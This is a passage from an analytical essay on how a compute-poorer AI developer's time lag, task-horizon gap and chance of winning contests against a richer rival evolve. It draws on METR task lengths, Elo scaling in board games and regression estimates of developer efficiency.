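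Both measures depend on the error rate on a single step. If each step of a task fails with probability ε, a model can complete about 0.69/ε steps before its chance of success drops to half. An error rate of 1% allows 69 steps, and 0.1% allows 693. As the error rate approaches zero, the success rate on a task of fixed length levels off near 100%, while the length of task the model can complete half the time keeps growing.

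The right measure depends on the customer. The paper describes two software engineers who use AI to write code. One checks the code after every few hours of work and wants it to be correct each time. Once both AI developers' models almost always achieve that, this engineer has little reason to pay more for the better model. The other engineer wants to hand over the longest possible task and will keep preferring the frontier model. A developer falling behind in compute may keep the first engineer as a customer but will probably lose the second.

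Actual progress has been faster than in the example, which is only a sketch. The example's trend gives a task length of about three hours for February 2026. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, was 12 hours. That estimate is very rough, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, but even the low end is above the trend. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also finds that growth in METR's measure accelerated by 40% in October 2024.

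A given lag produces a larger capability gap when progress is faster. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every seven months, the models of a developer 1.8 years behind can complete tasks about an eighth as long as frontier models can. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts recent growth at tenfold a year. At that rate, the same developer's models would complete tasks one sixty-third as long.

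### How far behind A falls

Developer A is in a much better position than a developer with a fixed budget, because its compute triples every year. A's time lag is calculated the same way, as the number of years since B had the effective compute that A has now.

The answer depends on how fast algorithms improve for both. The 2.8x used so far may be too slow for current conditions, so suppose they improve sixfold a year. A's effective compute then grows 3 × 6 = 18x a year and B's 4 × 6 = 24x. After five years A has 2 × 18^5 times B's starting amount. B reached that level after

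(ln 2 + 5 × ln 18) / ln 24 = 4.77 years

so A is 0.23 years behind, or about 2.8 months. Every further year adds 1 − ln 18 / ln 24 = 0.09 years, about 1.1 months. The next table compares this with slower algorithmic progress.

| Shared algorithmic progress | A's lag after 5 years | A's lag after 10 years | Added each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 months | 18.9 months | 2.5 months |
| 2.8x a year | 3.7 months | 10.8 months | 1.4 months |
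| 6x a year | 2.8 months | 8.2 months | 1.1 months |

Shared progress does not change the compute ratio, but it shortens A's lag because B reached A's current level more recently. In year five, A has 47% of B's compute but is less than three months behind. A developer that looks only at the compute ratio could easily think it is further behind than it is.

The lag is the same on every measure that depends only on effective compute, whether or not the measure has a maximum. The performance gap is the lag multiplied by B's recent rate of improvement on that measure. On a measure with a maximum, B's improvement eventually slows faster than A's lag grows, so the gap closes. But if task length keeps doubling every seven months, a lag of 2.8 months means that B's models complete tasks about a third longer than A's. By year ten the lag is 8.2 months, and B's tasks are more than twice as long.

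### The long run may come too late

Eventual convergence does little to help a developer that goes bankrupt first. In the first table above, the gap in loss takes until year ten to fall to half its peak. By year twenty the rival is spending about as much on training as the whole world produces in a year, so nobody will ever observe the last part of that curve.

How long a fixed-budget developer has to wait depends on the task. With the ratio of 0.55, it takes 1.8 times as long as the frontier to reach any given level, counting from March 2023. In the METR example, the frontier completes half of all one-hour tasks in early 2025, and the fixed-budget developer does so 1.6 years later. For tasks that take a person a month (about 167 hours), the frontier reaches the same success rate in mid-2029 and the fixed-budget developer around mid-2034. The fixed-budget developer catches up on each task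 in turn, but by then the leader is earning money from harder ones. A has a much shorter wait. With sixfold algorithmic progress, it reaches B's year-five level about three months after B.

Fogelson and colleagues accept this objection. Their theorems are about the limit, and they write that frontier models may pull ahead in the short term and stay ahead for a substantial period, even on measures where the gap eventually closes. This makes the theorems much less useful for planning three or four years ahead. The time lag is more useful over that period because planners can calculate it for any date.

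The paper also covers the case where both developers' effective compute grows as a power of time, t^a for one and t^b for the other, instead of exponentially. The gap still closes on the same measures as under exponential growth, but more slowly, and it still does not close on the others.

### Progress may slow or stay private

The fixed-budget developer relies on shared progress to advance, so the argument is weaker if that progress slows. Whitfill and colleagues give a reason it might. In their model, finding better algorithms takes experiments, which require compute. If the growth rate of research compute halves, growth in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete halves too, partly because algorithms improve more slowly. Using OpenAI's spending forecasts as of 2025, they projected that AI systems would reach a 50% success rate on one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029.

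A slowdown of this kind can lengthen A's lag even if A loses no more ground in compute. Suppose A has half of B's compute and the ratio stays constant. While effective compute grows 24x a year, A is 2.6 months behind B, the time effective compute takes to double. If hardware spending levels off and only the sixfold annual algorithmic progress remains, doubling takes longer and the lag grows to 4.6 months, though each month of lag then represents less progress.

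Developers may also keep their discoveries to themselves. In November 2026 Anthropic withheld details of what was speeding up its research, partly because they were commercially sensitive, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research* (2026). Fogelson and colleagues reply that developers still converge on bounded measures as long as some progress is shared. That is true, but the delay can become very long. If shared algorithmic progress in the METR example falls from 2.8x to 1.4x a year, and the frontier makes up the difference privately, then after four years the fixed-budget developer is 2.9 years behind instead of 1.8. It reaches 90% success on one-hour tasks 11 years after the frontier, compared with a little over three years if everything is shared.

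The worst case for A is that neither developer learns anything from the other. If each developer's algorithms improve in proportion to the growth of its own research compute, as in the model of Whitfill and colleagues, A's lag grows by 2.5 months a year. That matches the table's row with no shared progress and is more than twice the rate with sixfold shared progress.

Some methods also help large developers more than small ones, even when everyone knows about them. Fogelson and colleagues cite related work that found this pattern in much of the algorithmic progress so far, and they treat the effect as equivalent to faster growth in the frontier's budget. On that view, the bounded gap still closes, but later.

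### Reinforcement learning weakens the argument from loss

Gundlach and colleagues (2025) assume that both developers train on the same kind of text. Returns diminish because there is a limit to what an AI can learn about predicting human writing. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which an AI attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. An AI can learn things this way that the original text never contained. Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain whether their model holds for this kind of training.

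More recent data suggest that two developers could have identical losses and still be far apart in what their models can do. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss measures only the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. His post compares loss with a capability index that Anthropic uses internally. According to figures reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904 and its o3 has 0.902, but their index scores are 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137.

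Small differences in loss can also matter a lot. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, puts GPT-4's loss on OpenAI's own code at about 0.91. A later model with a loss of about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. (These losses are below the formula's floor of 1.7 because each kind of text has its own floor.) He expects smaller improvements in loss to bring larger leaps in ability as models approach the floor. If he is right, the gap in ability could widen even as the gap in loss closes.

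The same data cast doubt on near-term diminishing returns. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. A 2.8-month lag would mean a difference in loss of about 0.005 at the earlier rate and 0.037 at the recent one. OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation.

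The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the acceleration comes partly from how OpenAI measured loss, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. thezvi doubts this but notes that the test set is small. He adds that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from what it did after the first stage of training.

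This objection weakens the 2026 paper much less. Its theorem about bounded measures isn't stated in terms of loss or text, so it also covers models that learn by reinforcement, provided that more compute doesn't make them worse and that the slower developer can use the same methods. A's test scores will still approach B's. But the argument that A's models will become nearly as capable as B's in general depended on using loss as a proxy for ability, and I would not base a company's strategy on that assumption.

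### Compute spent when a model answers

Everything so far concerns training, but developers also improve answers by letting a model work for longer or try several times. Fogelson and colleagues apply the same test here. Take two equally trained models, one with a token budget that grows faster than the other's. In one common technique the model makes k attempts and a checker picks out a correct one. The success rate then roughly follows

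success = e^(a × k^b)

where a and b are negative. With a = −2 and b = −0.5, one attempt succeeds 14% of the time, 100 attempts succeed 82% of the time and 10,000 attempts 98%. The measure is bounded, so the gap closes even if one developer can always afford many more attempts.

The bigger spender may not gain much on measures without an upper limit either. Some evidence suggests that using more compute to answer brings sharply diminishing returns on one such measure, METR's task length. So far, the lasting advantage on that measure seems to come from training.

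Customers with a fixed budget catch up even faster than developers do. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the size of model a customer can run for a given price grows ninefold a year. Since a model ten times larger normally takes about 100 times as much compute to train, this is equivalent to an 81-fold annual increase in training compute, before counting better training methods. In the same paper, the best models' effective compute grows only 14-fold a year. Customers can therefore soon afford to run the best model on sale, and then they can go no further. Gundlach and colleagues say their method counts some progress twice, but the difference is large enough that it would remain after a sizeable correction.

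Fogelson and colleagues do not settle what happens when training and answering budgets grow together, or how much a developer earns by using extra compute to do more tasks instead of doing each one better. Doing more tasks has no obvious limit. If A and B had equally good models in year five and devoted the same share of compute to customers, B could still serve about twice as many.

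## Turning a compute ratio into a chance of winning

A can lose a growing share of its direct contests with B even if A's test scores approach B's. The clearest measurements of how compute affects the odds of winning come from board games, where programs can play each other thousands of times and the rules determine who won.

### Twice the compute wins two games in three

In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones used AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns a game by playing against itself, to train about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The limit on training compute rose from 10^12 operations on the smallest board to 10^17 on the largest. Jones varied network size and training length, saved 2,800 snapshots during training, and had them play one another 1,024 times per pair.

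The best models followed the same curve on every board. At first extra compute made no difference, then strength rose steadily with each doubling until it levelled off at perfect play. The earlier rule that a player with twice its opponent's compute wins two-thirds of the time applies to the rising part of the curve.

Jones points out that a much simpler game gives the same result. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and whoever holds the highest number wins. If A draws two numbers and B draws one, each of the three is equally likely to be the highest, so A wins two times in three. If A draws m numbers and B draws n, A wins with probability m/(m + n), so its odds are m to n, which is the compute ratio R. Perhaps each Hex program has a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, and the one with the better strategy wins. Jones had evidence from only one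 game and was not prepared to call the similarity more than a coincidence.

The random-number game does describe one real use of compute, which is to attempt a problem many times and keep the best result. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the odds of winning then equal the ratio of attempts, however the scores are distributed, as long as the attempts are independent and there are no ties.

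### From Elo ratings to a formula

Researchers usually report playing strength as an Elo rating, a scale that comes from chess. Only differences between ratings matter. A player rated d points above its opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance if there are no draws.

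Elo ratings are a logarithmic version of the older Bradley-Terry model, which gives each player a positive strength γ. Player A beats player B with probability γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B). Equivalently, each player holds γ lottery tickets and a single draw picks the winner. Fogelson and colleagues credit this picture to Toby Ord. A player's Elo rating is 400 × log10 γ.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, use this link to turn ratings into odds. Suppose a player's rating rises by c points each time its compute grows tenfold. Its strength is then proportional to its compute raised to the power c/400. That power is the contest exponent, k. Putting the two developers' strengths into the Bradley-Terry formula and dividing through by B's gives

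win probability = R^k / (1 + R^k)

The odds are therefore R^k. With k = 1, they equal the compute ratio, as in the random-number game. A smaller k means compute matters less, and at k = 0 both developers are equally likely to win.

### Most measured exponents are closer to 0.6 than to 1

Jones measured a slope of 500 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute, which makes k 1.25. A player with twice its opponent's compute would then win 70% of games, which the two-thirds rule rounds down slightly.

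Neumann and Gros found a much lower k of 0.55 for both Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players try to line up five pieces and rotate a quarter of the board each turn. They trained AlphaZero on the two games and rated 1,326 Connect Four agents and 714 Pentago agents. They don't know why Hex is so different. One possibility is that Jones made the networks deeper as well as wider, while they only made theirs wider.

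Estimates from other games are close to the lower figure. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) found that, historically, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points for chess programs and 246 more for Go programs. This is a correlation, and the programs themselves also improved over the period. Computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in playing strength in chess but only 49% in Go.

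Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) extended the method to two single-player video games, Starpilot and Craftax, in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*. They ran every agent on the same levels and counted the higher score on each level as a win. A forum post, *benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, reports that a 2013 version of the chess program Stockfish gained 189 points from eight times the compute.

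| Contest | Elo points per tenfold compute | k | Chance of winning with twice the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 500 | 1.25 | 70% |
| Highest random number | 400 | 1 | 67% |
| Go, historical | 246 | 0.62 | 60% |
| Chess, historical | 242 | 0.61 | 60% |
| Starpilot | 241 | 0.60 | 60% |
| Craftax | 224 | 0.56 | 60% |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 220 | 0.55 | 59% |
| Stockfish, 2013 version | 209 | 0.52 | 59% |

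The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the chess and Go figures mostly reflect compute used during play, while the others reflect compute used in training. Neumann and Gros put more weight on the existence of a power law than on its exponent, which better-tuned training could change. A planner who needs an exponent should probably use a range from 0.5 to 1.

### A's chance over ten years

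In the running example, the compute ratio after t years is R = 2 × 0.75^t. The next table puts this ratio into the formula, with k = 1 in the last two columns.

| Year | R | A's chance, k = 1 | A's chance, k = 0.5 | A's Elo lead over B | A's Elo gain since year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 67% | 59% | 120 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 60% | 55% | 70 | 191 |
| 2 | 1.13 | 53% | 51% | 20 | 382 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 46% | 48% | −30 | 573 |
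| 4 | 0.63 | 39% | 44% | −79 | 763 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 32% | 41% | −129 | 954 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 10% | 25% | −379 | 1,908 |

A gets stronger every year. By year five, its latest model would beat its year-zero model 243 times for every loss, since A then has 243 times as much compute. It still loses to B two times in three, because B gains 241 points a year and A gains only 191. Progress that both developers share doesn't change A's chance of beating B.

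The decline is easiest to see in the logarithm of the odds:

ln(odds) = k × (ln 2 − t × ln(4/3))

The log-odds of winning fall in a straight line over time. With k = 1, they start at 0.69 and fall by 0.29, or 50 Elo points, every year. The probability of winning falls by about seven percentage points a year for the first five years, then more slowly as it approaches zero.

Halving k halves both the starting advantage and the annual loss. The two developers are still level after 2.4 years for any k, because odds of R^k are even whenever R is 1. A therefore benefits from contests that depend heavily on compute while it is ahead, and from contests that depend more on luck or other skills once it has fallen behind.

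A can also make up for weaker training by using more compute on each move. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a small network trained for two and a half days rated 1,658 when it chose moves without searching ahead and 3,251 when it searched 100,000 positions per move. In Hex, Jones found that a tenfold increase in training compute makes up for having about 15 times less compute during play. At that rate, A would need about 2.4 times as much compute per move as B in year five to play on equal terms. A has only half of B's total compute, so it could do this for a few important contests but not for all of them.

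### Where the rule stops

The formula assumes that more compute still improves play. In Connect Four, the ratings of Neumann and Gros's agents climb in a straight line until the agents play almost as well as a perfect program, then stop rising. B's extra compute is then useless, and A catches up. The result then depends on the game. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists several games that mathematicians or computers have solved. Perfect play in checkers always ends in a draw. In Connect Four the player who moves first can always win, so two perfect players who take turns going first each win half their games.

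Harder games take more compute to play perfectly. In Hex, the compute needed for perfect play grows sevenfold each time the board gains a row and a column. B could master the next board size every 1.4 years and A every 1.8 years, so B would always be ahead on boards that neither has mastered.

Draws are a problem well before that. Elo counts a draw as half a win, so a "32% chance" is an average score of 0.32, which over 100 games could mean 32 wins and 68 losses, or 64 draws and 36 losses. If a draw leaves a contested prize with its current holder, those two records are worth very different amounts.

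More compute can make a player worse. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, trained agents on checkers and on Oware, a board game in which players capture seeds. Ratings rose with the size of the network up to a point and then fell. The Oware agents had not reached perfect play, since agents with different training settings got higher ratings. In both games pieces leave the board, so many different games reach the same few endings, and those endings appear very often in training. The largest Oware networks learned these easy positions better but lost some of what they had learned about openings, where the game is usually decided. Chess and Go games don't converge in this way. B is always the first to try a new scale, so it will also be the first to discover when a training method stops working.

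The slope may also flatten gradually. Zheng and colleagues fitted their law on smaller runs, then trained agents with 100 times as much compute as the largest of those runs. The law's predictions were about 80 points too high in both Starpilot and Craftax. Over that last hundredfold increase, agents gained about 200 points per tenfold increase in compute in Starpilot and 185 in Craftax, which lowers k to about 0.5. Zheng and colleagues also doubt that one law covers every environment.

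Elo itself has two further problems. A single rating per player assumes that if X usually beats Y and Y usually beats Z, then X usually beats Z. Rock-paper-scissors breaks that assumption, and so might a contest in which A builds a system to exploit B's weaknesses. Ratings also depend on the opponents. The Stockfish post warns that testing a program against versions of itself inflates rating differences, and most of the exponents above come from matches between closely related systems.

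### Little evidence on language models

Language models now play each other regularly, but developers rarely disclose how much compute they used for training, and no published study appears to have measured k for these games. The available ratings suggest that other factors matter more than compute. In *Game Arena* (2026), Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues had ten leading models play chess, 40 games per pair. Google's Gemini 3 Pro rated 1,325 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 rated 236. For compute alone to explain that gap, Gemini would have needed about 530 times as much as Claude if k = 1, or about 90,000 times as much if k = 0.55, and neither ratio is plausible for two companies of this size.

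The format may be part of the explanation. The models received the position as text, with no list of legal moves, and lost the game after four illegal attempts at one move. Differences in training probably matter as well. OpenAI's older o3 rated above its newer GPT-5.2, and Google's cheaper Gemini 3 Flash was only 28 points behind Gemini 3 Pro. Plomecka and colleagues also report each model's cost per turn, and higher cost is only loosely associated with better chess. The closest thing to support for a scaling rule is a poker experiment that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues cite, in which larger models and better reasoners tended to do better over about 3,800 hands.

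The evidence is better for compute that a model uses while it works. Liu and colleagues gave four coding agents, including Codex and Claude Code, up to 100 million tokens for each of 14 open-ended problems, such as packing shapes tightly or speeding up a program. They compared each agent's best solution at one budget with its best solutions at other budgets. Several agents at first gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens, so k was above 1. By the largest budgets, all four were gaining less than 400 points per tenfold increase in the pooled results, so restarting from scratch several times would have used the extra tokens better.

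How an agent divides its compute can matter as much as the amount. On one packing problem, with a total of 100 million tokens, three medium-length sessions beat a single long one by 264 Elo points and ten short ones by 355. A 264-point lead means winning 82% of contests. Getting the same advantage in the random-number game would take 4.6 times as much compute, more than B's edge over A in year five. These results come from one problem and one model, though the same approach also won on a second benchmark. Liu and colleagues suspect that agents commit early to one idea and then struggle to abandon it. In their simple model of this, a session with ten times the budget eventually beats a shorter one only half the time, so k falls to zero.

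### Trading, contracts, cyber conflict and the market for models

Negotiation is the commercial contest with the most direct evidence. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) had AI agents haggle over consumer goods and found that larger models bargain better, and that the seller's choice of model matters more than the buyer's. In the supply-chain negotiations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), GPT-5.2 earned $931 selling to the smaller GPT-5 mini, and GPT-5 mini earned $680 selling to GPT-5.2. The weaker model still made a substantial profit, so in bargaining like this, falling behind costs A part of its margin on each deal. Falling behind does much more harm in the high-speed trading that Pilz and colleagues describe, because the faster trader takes the whole opportunity.

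More than two developers often bid for a contract. In the lottery picture, A's chance is its tickets divided by everyone's tickets. Against three rivals that each have B's compute, with k = 1, A's chance falls from 40% to 14% over five years. New rivals add tickets, so A's chance can fall even if its compute ratio with every existing rival stays the same.

Cyber conflict fits the formula least well. Both sides in chess have the same task, but in cyber conflict attackers look for vulnerabilities while defenders patch them and watch for intruders. Fogelson and colleagues note that these are different abilities, which may not be measurable on the same scale. Attackers can also try repeatedly. If A attacks B and each attempt has a 32% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 98%. Real attempts are rarely independent, since a defender who notices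 the first will usually close that route, but an attacker can still succeed overall with much lower odds per attempt than a defender needs.

Many targets also don't improve at all. Fogelson and colleagues point out that any cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, even though far stronger chess programs exist. Similarly, A's chance against a company that never updates its defences rises every year, however far A has fallen behind B.

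In the market for AI models, A's share of customers depends on how they choose. If each customer tries both models on its own work and keeps the better one, A's share equals its win probability, or about a third in year five with k = 1. If every customer buys the top model in the same ranking, the leader gets nearly all of them. Price, habit and the difficulty of switching keep real markets away from both extremes.

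### When a tiny lead takes the whole prize

Suppose the government contract mentioned earlier, which goes to the best-scoring model, is worth $100 million. If k were extremely large, the developer with more compute would always score higher, so the contract would be worth $100 million to A for 2.4 years and nothing afterwards. With k = 1, luck gives the developer with less compute a better chance, and the value to A declines gradually. A's expected prize is $53 million after two years and $46 million after three.

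Fogelson and colleagues add that such a prize can keep going to the leader even when scores converge, because the leader always has some advantage, however tiny. Whether A can win by luck then depends on how precisely the buyer measures. If A's model answers 98% of questions correctly and B's answers 99%, A scores higher 18% of the time and ties 21% of the time on a test of 100 questions. On a test of 10,000 questions, B practically always wins.

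Long contests remove luck in the same way. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had each pair of models play 20,000 hands of poker, half with the cards swapped, so that good cards would not decide the result. In *CodeClash* (2025), models write competing programs over 15 rounds, and the winner of most rounds takes the tournament. If rounds were independent and k were 1 in each, A's chance of winning such a tournament would fall from 91% to 7% in five years, while its chance of winning a single round would fall from 67% to 32%. The rounds in *CodeClash* are not independent, so the real effect is smaller.

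The timing of releases also gives the follower a chance. In the previous section's example, A is 2.8 months behind B in year five. If both developers release a model every six months and A's come out halfway between B's, each new model from A competes with one that B finished three months earlier. A's model is very slightly better and holds first place until B's next release. A would win every contest for half the year with less than half of B's compute. This timing stops working in the following year, when the lag passes three months. A could then wait longer after each of B's releases, but its time in first place would keep shrinking, and by year ten, with a lag of 8.2 months, it would never lead.

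## Correcting for differences in efficiency

The calculations so far assume that A and B get the same performance from the same compute. If A has better methods, its smaller budget goes further and R understates its position. The correction is to multiply R by E, which is A's efficiency divided by B's:

effective compute ratio = R × E

E is the compute B needs to reach a level of performance that both developers can reach, divided by the compute A needs. If B needs 3 × 10^25 operations to match a model that A trained with 2 × 10^25, E is 1.5. R × E replaces R in the formulas for the crossover time and the chance of winning. In year five of the running example, R is 0.47, so A must be 2.1 times as efficient as B to match it, rising to 8.9 times by year ten.

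### A one-off advantage runs out

Suppose A invents a method that doubles its efficiency, and B never gets it. A's effective lead at the start is then fourfold instead of twofold, and the crossover comes after 4.8 years instead of 2.4. From then on A falls behind just as it would have without the method, because E raises the ratio once while B's faster growth lowers it every year. The delay is

delay = ln E / ln(b/a)

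| A's efficiency relative to B's | Delay | A's lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | none | 2.4 years |
| 1.33x | 1.0 year | 3.4 years |
| 2x | 2.4 years | 4.8 years |
| 4x | 4.8 years | 7.2 years |
| 10x | 8.0 years | 10.4 years |

To hold its position for good, A has to widen its advantage every year. If A's efficiency improves by a factor g(A) each year and B's by g(B), the effective ratio changes each year by a factor of

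(3 × g(A)) / (4 × g(B))

This equals 1 only if g(A) is 4/3 of g(B). For example, A's efficiency has to improve 3.7x a year when B's improves 2.8x, and 8x when B's improves 6x. If g(A) is only 1.2 times g(B), A's lead still lasts 6.6 years.

The requirement compounds, though. To hold its twofold effective lead, A would have to be 4.2 times as efficient as B after five years and almost 18 times as efficient after ten. Few developers could keep an advantage that large, because rivals copy good methods.

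### Efficiency differences among 809 models

Mertens and colleagues have the best public data on how large such advantages get. They collected training compute and scores on the MMLU-Pro knowledge test for 809 models that came out between October 2022 and March 2025, and fitted this regression:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log10(compute) + period + developer + remainder

Here y is a model's score after a correction for lucky guesses, so the left side is the log-odds of a correct answer. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 2.2 and would raise a score of 50% to 69%. The period term captures progress that all developers share. The developer term captures whatever one company does better than others with the same compute, which the paper calls the company's "secret sauce". The remainder is specific to the individual model.

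Dividing any of these terms by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result converts it into an equivalent multiple of compute. The term for shared progress in the latest period, early 2023 to late 2024, is 0.69, which is equivalent to 7.5x as much compute.

The differences between developers are larger. Microsoft has the largest factor, having used compute 60.5 times as efficiently as the small developers that serve as the baseline, while DeepSeek's factor is 2.3. But the largest factors belong to companies that mostly released small models. Applying the same conversion to the published coefficients gives about 13 for xAI, 10 for OpenAI, 9 for Anthropic and 6 for Google, so the companies most like A and B are within a factor of about two of one another.

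That is too little to change the running example much. A 1.2x advantage, like OpenAI's over Anthropic, would delay the crossover by about eight months. When the regression is restricted to larger models from major developers, the estimate of OpenAI's advantage rises to 1.75x, which would delay the crossover by nearly two years. Neither figure is reliable. In the full sample, the standard errors for both companies are almost as large as the estimated effects.

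Efficiency also varies among models from the same developer. After allowing for compute and release period, a model at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. If this spread follows a bell curve on a log scale, a model one standard deviation above its developer's average is about 4.3 times as efficient as that average, which is twice the advantage A needs to match B in year five. A randomly chosen model from A would then beat one from B about 36% of the time, close to the 32% from the contest formula with k = 1. The spread among flagship models is probably narrower, since the 41-fold gap also reflects specialised models and errors in the data.

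### Compute's share at the frontier

Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores. The 80–90% share applies to the frontier, where Mertens and colleagues compare the best model from their earliest period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best from their latest, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. They also compare two small models that score about the same, Google's Flan-UL2 and Nvidia's later Minitron 4B. The table breaks down the change in log-odds for each pair.

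| Source of change | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, extra compute accounts for more than the whole improvement, and GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's standards. Compute's share of the best model's performance rose from 77% to 88%. Among small models, better methods account for nearly all the improvement. Minitron scored slightly higher than Flan-UL2 with one-fiftieth of the compute, and shared progress and the developer's own methods contributed about equally.

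So good methods would help A more with cheap models than with frontier models. They would also lower A's cost of serving users, because smaller models take less compute to run.

The frontier result has weaknesses. The data leave out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because nobody knew how much compute they used while doing so. When Mertens and colleagues added ten of these models, frontier progress depended less on scale, but scale was still the largest factor. Companies also rarely disclose the compute behind closed models, so the paper relies on outside estimates for 16 of them. Scale was still the largest factor when these 16 were excluded.

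A more serious problem is the choice of models. By these estimates, GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 and came out 19 months later. That is growth of about 200x a year, compared with the industry's usual 4x or so. The jump is so large partly because Llama 2 was behind the frontier when it came out; OpenAI had released the stronger GPT-4 four months earlier. At 4x a year, compute would have grown about ninefold in 19 months and added 0.76 to the log-odds, roughly as much as shared progress did. The regression's estimate of the value of each tenfold increase in compute may well be right, but the 80–90% figure is based on an unusual pair of models.

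### Kaplan credits algorithms

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in December 2026, writing that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and IT之家 reports that many used far fewer. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the 10^26 figure includes reinforcement learning.

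For comparison, Mertens and colleagues put GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10^27 operations, 40 times Kaplan's threshold. If that estimate is right, Anthropic built better models about a year later with less than a fortieth of the compute. Kaplan adds that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. The forecaster Vladimir Nesov seems to agree, and in a reply to backslashN halved an earlier guess about the compute behind Anthropic's Opus 4 models. Nesov also points out that "most" allows for the largest models, Fable and Mythos, to have used more than 10^26 operations.

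Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. The gain came from reinforcement learning. This supports Kaplan only in part, because reinforcement learning also uses compute, and the loss figures don't show how much it used.

The evaluator METR has seen Anthropic's internal data, and its findings support the same conclusion. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR estimated the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and "confidently" ruled out growth in training compute as the cause. METR's best guess was that AI itself was helping with the research. But this explains only the acceleration, so steadily growing compute could still account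 for much of the progress Anthropic was making before it sped up.

### How far the two accounts conflict

The study and the post mostly cover different periods. The study ends before any of the 2026 Claude models came out and omits the models behind much of the recent progress. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before, and that the change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. Most of the study's data come from before that shift or from models it did not affect.

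They also use different measures. MMLU-Pro is a single test of knowledge, and larger models do much better on it. Anthropic's index combines many tests, including tasks on which reinforcement learning has greatly improved performance. GPT-4.5, the study's best model, scored lower on that index than o1, a reasoning model OpenAI had released earlier, so it was not the frontier model in early 2025 on this broader measure.

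Definitions account for some of the rest. Algorithmic progress covers better data as well as better algorithms, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the name a bit misleading. Mertens and colleagues split that progress into a shared part, a company part and a model part, but they can estimate the company part only as a constant. So if a company's methods improve faster than its rivals', the excess is counted in the remainder.

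Some conflict remains because "recent years" presumably includes 2023 and 2024, when the study finds that compute drove nearly all the progress at the frontier. Inflated compute estimates don't resolve it. If GPT-4.5 used a tenth of the compute in the data, and the slope stayed the same, compute's contribution would fall from 2.9 to 2.1, still about twice that of shared progress and company methods combined. The 5,000-fold jump in compute matters more, because with ordinary growth, by the study's own slope, compute and shared progress would contribute about equally. Kaplan is probably right about 2026, and for 2023–2024 an even split is easier to defend than either extreme.

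Kaplan also wrote that compute may still be the most important resource for AI research. This can be true even if training runs are small, because a run of 10^26 operations would use only a tiny part of Anthropic's compute. The company ended 2025 with the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100 chips, each capable of roughly 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that rate, the whole fleet would perform 10^26 operations in about two and a half days. Much of the remaining compute goes to experiments that help developers find better algorithms.

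Kaplan's post offers A little reassurance, because progress that also benefits B does not change the ratio. A needs a high E, which the post does not estimate. OpenAI has not published comparable figures for its own 2026 models.

### Methods that work better at larger scale

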